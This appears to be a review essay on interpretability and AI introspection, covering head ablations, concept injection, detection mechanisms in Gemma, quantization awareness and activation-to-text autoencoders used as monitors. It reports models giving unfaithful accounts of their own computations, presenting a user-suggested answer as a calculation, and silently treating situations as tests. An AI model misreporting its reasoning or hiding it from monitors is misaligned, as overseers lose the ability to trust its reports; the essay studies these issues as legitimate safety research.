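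Comparing a chosen set of heads with one random set is also not enough. Even if the chosen set does more damage than all *R* random sets, the p-value is 1/(*R* + 1), which is 0.5 for one random set, 0.048 for twenty and 0.004 for 250. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) forced sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one part of an image and measured how far this moved the answer. Layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a chosen set could look impressive or useless depending on which random set it was compared with. None of the chosen sets did better than the random ones.

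Blocking the heads from the image gave a clearer result. For two of the 12 ways of choosing heads, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, more than blocking any of 250 random sets did. Kadir and Sonntag also tried lesions designed to cause general damage, including whole layers and sets of 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025. This is good evidence that the model needs those heads to use the image, though they may also have other uses.

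A programming mistake can also spread the damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way of writing the code that zeroes part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads. This removes a little of every head's contribution, while the researcher believes that only one head is off.

### Choosing the parts and testing them

If researchers select the heads that caused the most harm when disabled, some will have been selected by chance, and testing them on the same inputs will exaggerate their importance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) avoids this by selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Jiang and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem than most, because they selected heads by probe accuracy and tested them by measuring the damage from disabling them.

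After their test with the blue strawberry, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on pictures with other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand. This is a harder test than using more pictures of oddly coloured objects. Disabling the heads found this time changed 38–59% of answers from stored knowledge and 4–14% of answers about the picture. The asymmetry remained but was smaller than with colours. With only 17 to 33 pictures per model, they chose and tested the heads on the same pictures. A cleaner test would have been to disable the heads from the colour test on the new pictures.

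The choice of heads to disable can depend more on how they are ranked than on the data used to rank them. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of an image. When they did this separately on two random halves of the same data, the two lists of 100 heads shared 96 to 99 heads. When they measured attention from the words of the question or the answer instead of the last word of the prompt, typically only 49 of the 100 heads stayed on the list. Two groups could therefore each publish a stable list of "visual heads" for the same model, with only about half of the heads appearing on both lists.

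Heads can also pass all these tests without being specific to a task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose five heads in GPT-2 small for their role in copying repeated text and tested them on new examples against 1,000 matched random sets. Disabling the five heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the new examples. But the evidence that the five heads mattered specifically for copying was not robust.

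## Planting an internal state and asking the model to report it

When researchers disable an attention head, they know its location but still have to work out what it represented. They can avoid this problem by adding an internal state whose meaning they already know and asking the model to report it. They have mostly tried this with text prompts rather than images, but the question is still whether what a model writes about its internal state depends on that state.

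### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. To find a direction for "bread" in one of Anthropic's Claude models, he records the model's internal state just before it answers the prompt "Tell me about bread". He then subtracts the average state for the same prompt with other words:

bread vector = state for "bread" − average state for other words

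In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From the line before the question until the end of the answer, he adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer:

new state = old state + strength × bread vector

Lindsey counts a response as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before naming the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model with a bread vector in its residual stream tends to write about bread, even though the conversation never mentions it, and could then work out from its own text that something is odd. One trial didn't count as a success because the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was strange and changed its answer.

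Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. This figure is slightly inflated because Lindsey chose the settings by their results. Without an injection, the standard Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

He injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" to check whether they simply made the model say "yes" more often, and they didn't. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that was the easiest way to bring up an injected concept such as bread. To test this, he told the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections.

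Most injections failed, and some of the failures resemble blindsight, because the planted state affected the text even though the model's output did not acknowledge it. With the vector for "ocean", the model wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether a model's account of its own past behaviour depends on its earlier states. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

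If he adds the bread vector to the model's states at the sentence, before the forced reply, the model more often accepts the word as intended and makes up a reason why it came to mind. The vector for a different word doesn't have this effect, and neither does the bread vector if he adds it only after the reply, during the follow-up question. So the model's answer depends on its states from before the word appeared, as well as on the text of the conversation.

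Those states needn't represent an intention. The vector comes from a moment when the model was about to write about bread, so it probably resembles a prediction that "bread" comes next. The model could produce the result just by comparing the word with that prediction. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, while detection of injected thoughts peaked at a different layer, so the two tests probably involve different mechanisms.

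Like the split-brain patient P.S. explaining the shovel, the model gives a plausible reason for something whose real cause the experimenter knows. But P.S. made up a reason because his speaking hemisphere lacked the real one, whereas the model's report is wrong because it does have access to an earlier state, which the researcher planted. P.S. had also really chosen the shovel, while the model never chose "bread".

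Choice blindness may be a closer human parallel. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Rebouillat and colleagues later found that such reports combine internal evidence about the decision with what people are shown, and that misleading feedback influences them more when the internal evidence is weak. Lindsey's result would be consistent with the model combining evidence in a similar way, though he falsified the internal evidence as well as the outcome.

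### How a model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that lets Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detect injected states. At the injection layer and strength they used, the model detected about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms. They divided the output of its feed-forward parts into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text.

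Some of these features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. Others, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes" when enough of them are active. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each sensitive to different directions. For granite, some respond to geological terms and others to interjections in informal text.

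To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gates into a run without an injection, the model reported detecting a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore explain much, but not all, of the effect.

They also tested the simpler explanation that some vectors happen to point towards "yes". If subtracting concept B from concept A gives a vector that points towards "yes", subtracting A from B must give one that points away. But the model detected both vectors for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

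The ability to tell injections from controls appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Some of that training also seems to suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's internal states that makes it refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A change of criterion is enough to explain these figures in the signal detection model that Phillips applied to G.Y. With *d*′ fixed at 1.8, lowering the criterion *k* from 3.05 to 1.45 raises detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0.1% to 7%. The unmodified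 Gemma would then have about the same signal as the modified one, and a criterion about as strict as G.Y.'s.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that, when always present, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, still without false alarms. The vector probably did more than make the model more likely to say "yes", because that alone would have produced false alarms.

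### Detecting something without knowing what

A model could report an injected concept correctly without having access to the concept's content. For example, it might detect only that its processing is disturbed, and then name bread because the injected vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue for this explanation in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, after testing 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

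Their most striking evidence is the models' wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the concept, it should sometimes make near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended towards concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lindsey saw something similar in Claude when he injected the negatives of his concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning. Claude detected them about as often as the original vectors and named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

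Wrong guesses can't show whether a model ever has access to the content, though, because trials in which it did would probably end in correct guesses and be excluded from this analysis. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, whereas correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. This timing is what one would expect if the model first produces a default word and the injected vector sometimes overcomes it.

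Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Resetting Gemma's gates, by contrast, sharply reduced detection. When the researchers began the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model finish it, correct naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Together, the results look like a double dissociation between detecting and naming, although the experiments used different models and measured naming differently.

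Differences between layers complicate this. An injection also made Qwen say "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had an injected thought, and in many layers it did so as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. Qwen said "yes" more often about itself only in roughly layers 20 to 35. In those layers, stopping the injection made no reliable difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so information about the concept must have survived in the states from the prompt. That information could still have influenced the choice of words directly, without the model separately representing what the disturbance was.

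Even in the better layers, some of the "yes" answers were plainly false. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so false "yes" answers don't account for all of the apparent detection, but the raw rates overstate how often it detected them.

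The evidence suggests that these models detect a disturbance but mostly don't identify it by introspection. This might happen as it does in Gemma, where the evidence carriers contain some information about the concept but the gates reduce it to "yes" or "no". The models loosely resemble the patients in Garric and colleagues' study who could tell that a target was there but not what it was.

In a stricter test, the researcher would stop the injection before the model answers and offer it two concepts that it is equally likely to name by default. The researcher would also ask a second question, such as "Pick one of these words", with the same states left over from the injection. If the model picked the injected concept at least as often on the second question as when asked what had been injected, the leftover states would explain its success without introspection.

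The same test would help with X-rays. A researcher could add the internal state for a shadow at the left lung base while the model reads a clear X-ray. A model that detected only a disturbance might write that the image is abnormal and then describe a common abnormality, just as Qwen said "apple". Its description would match the planted state only when that state represented a common finding.

### When the whole model is altered

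Injection adds a brief disturbance to an otherwise normal model. Quantization is a lasting change that stores all the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether four open models could tell that this had happened to them. (Anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of their own deficit, as in Anton's syndrome.)

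Researchers asked 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model whether anything was wrong, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. None of the models could answer reliably, even after reading a sample of their own output. But after the first quantized layer, a probe on the last token of the prompt identified the version almost perfectly (chance is one in three). A similar probe given only the models' written responses was right less than 40% of the time.

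Izawa and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions, to report the number of bits. The models soon answered perfectly, though all three versions received identical prompts. But when the researchers used a different quantization method, the 8-bit models reported 16 bits. Even changing a setting within the same method greatly reduced accuracy. The training had connected particular internal patterns to particular answers but hadn't taught the models to recognise quantization in general.

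The original failure is less surprising than the near-perfect probes make it seem, because the probes learned from labelled examples of all three versions, while a 4-bit model has no record of its states at 16 bits. On Michel and colleagues' account of Anton's syndrome, noticing a loss requires comparing input with an expectation. Injection may be easier to detect because it starts partway through the prompt, so the model can compare it with the earlier text. Unlike patients with anosognosia, who may once have been able to monitor the ability they lost, these models probably never learned to monitor their weights.

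### Carrying the one

Models also misreport processes that no one has disturbed. In a 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

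Changing features, as well as reading them, supports the account of the internal process. In another sum, replacing the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model looks up the last digit.

This is a single dissociation, in which the model adds correctly but misreports how it did so. A likely reason is that it learned to add by predicting answers and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the calculation. The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a method, and the schoolbook method is a good answer to that. A fairer test would ask the model whether the schoolbook method or the two parallel pathways better described what it had just done.

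In another example from the same study, the model's written reasoning did match its internal process. When it was asked for the square root of 0.64, its internal features computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. But when it was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and a user suggested that the answer was 4, the features worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, which the text presented as the result of a calculation. Changing the user's suggestion changed the answer the model reached in the cosine problem, while a suggested answer didn't change the square root. The same model can therefore report one calculation accurately and misrepresent another, so a general verdict on its reports is misleading.

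### Turning internal states into text

If a model's own reports are unreliable, a separate tool might describe its states instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a model for this. The first, the verbalizer, turns an internal state *h* into a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a state *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* small. The usual score compares this with the error from always guessing the average state:

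score = 1 − (average squared error of *ĥ*) / (average squared error of guessing the average state)

Three Claude models had reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing this down.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state, so the second could be false and barely lower the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

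Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data partly support the objection. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. But false claims on related subjects also helped more than false claims on unrelated ones, so reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the text's subject as well as on whether it is true. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. All these claims were about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. People want the tool for claims about what the model is doing with that text, which are much harder to check.

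The objection shows that a good reconstruction isn't enough to confirm a description, but the descriptions could still usually be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some of them by intervention. At the end of a line of verse, the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", according to one description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse". This is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of evidence but point out that it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

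When the verbalizer describes a vision-language model's internal state, it can also add plausible details that the state doesn't contain, because it is a complete language model itself. If it describes a state as representing fluid in the left lung, that detail might come from the X-ray or from the verbalizer's training. Researchers could check by planting a known visual state and seeing whether the description changes to match.

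The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, avoids some of this by reading out individual concepts instead of writing an account of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses, partly by filtering out spurious words. A list of words leaves less room for an invented explanation, but it doesn't show what the model does with each concept.

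Anthropic's researchers advise people to read the descriptions for recurring themes, not individual claims, and to confirm what they find by other methods. By December 2026 the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal states into text, though it didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey supports using them anyway because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what the model does.
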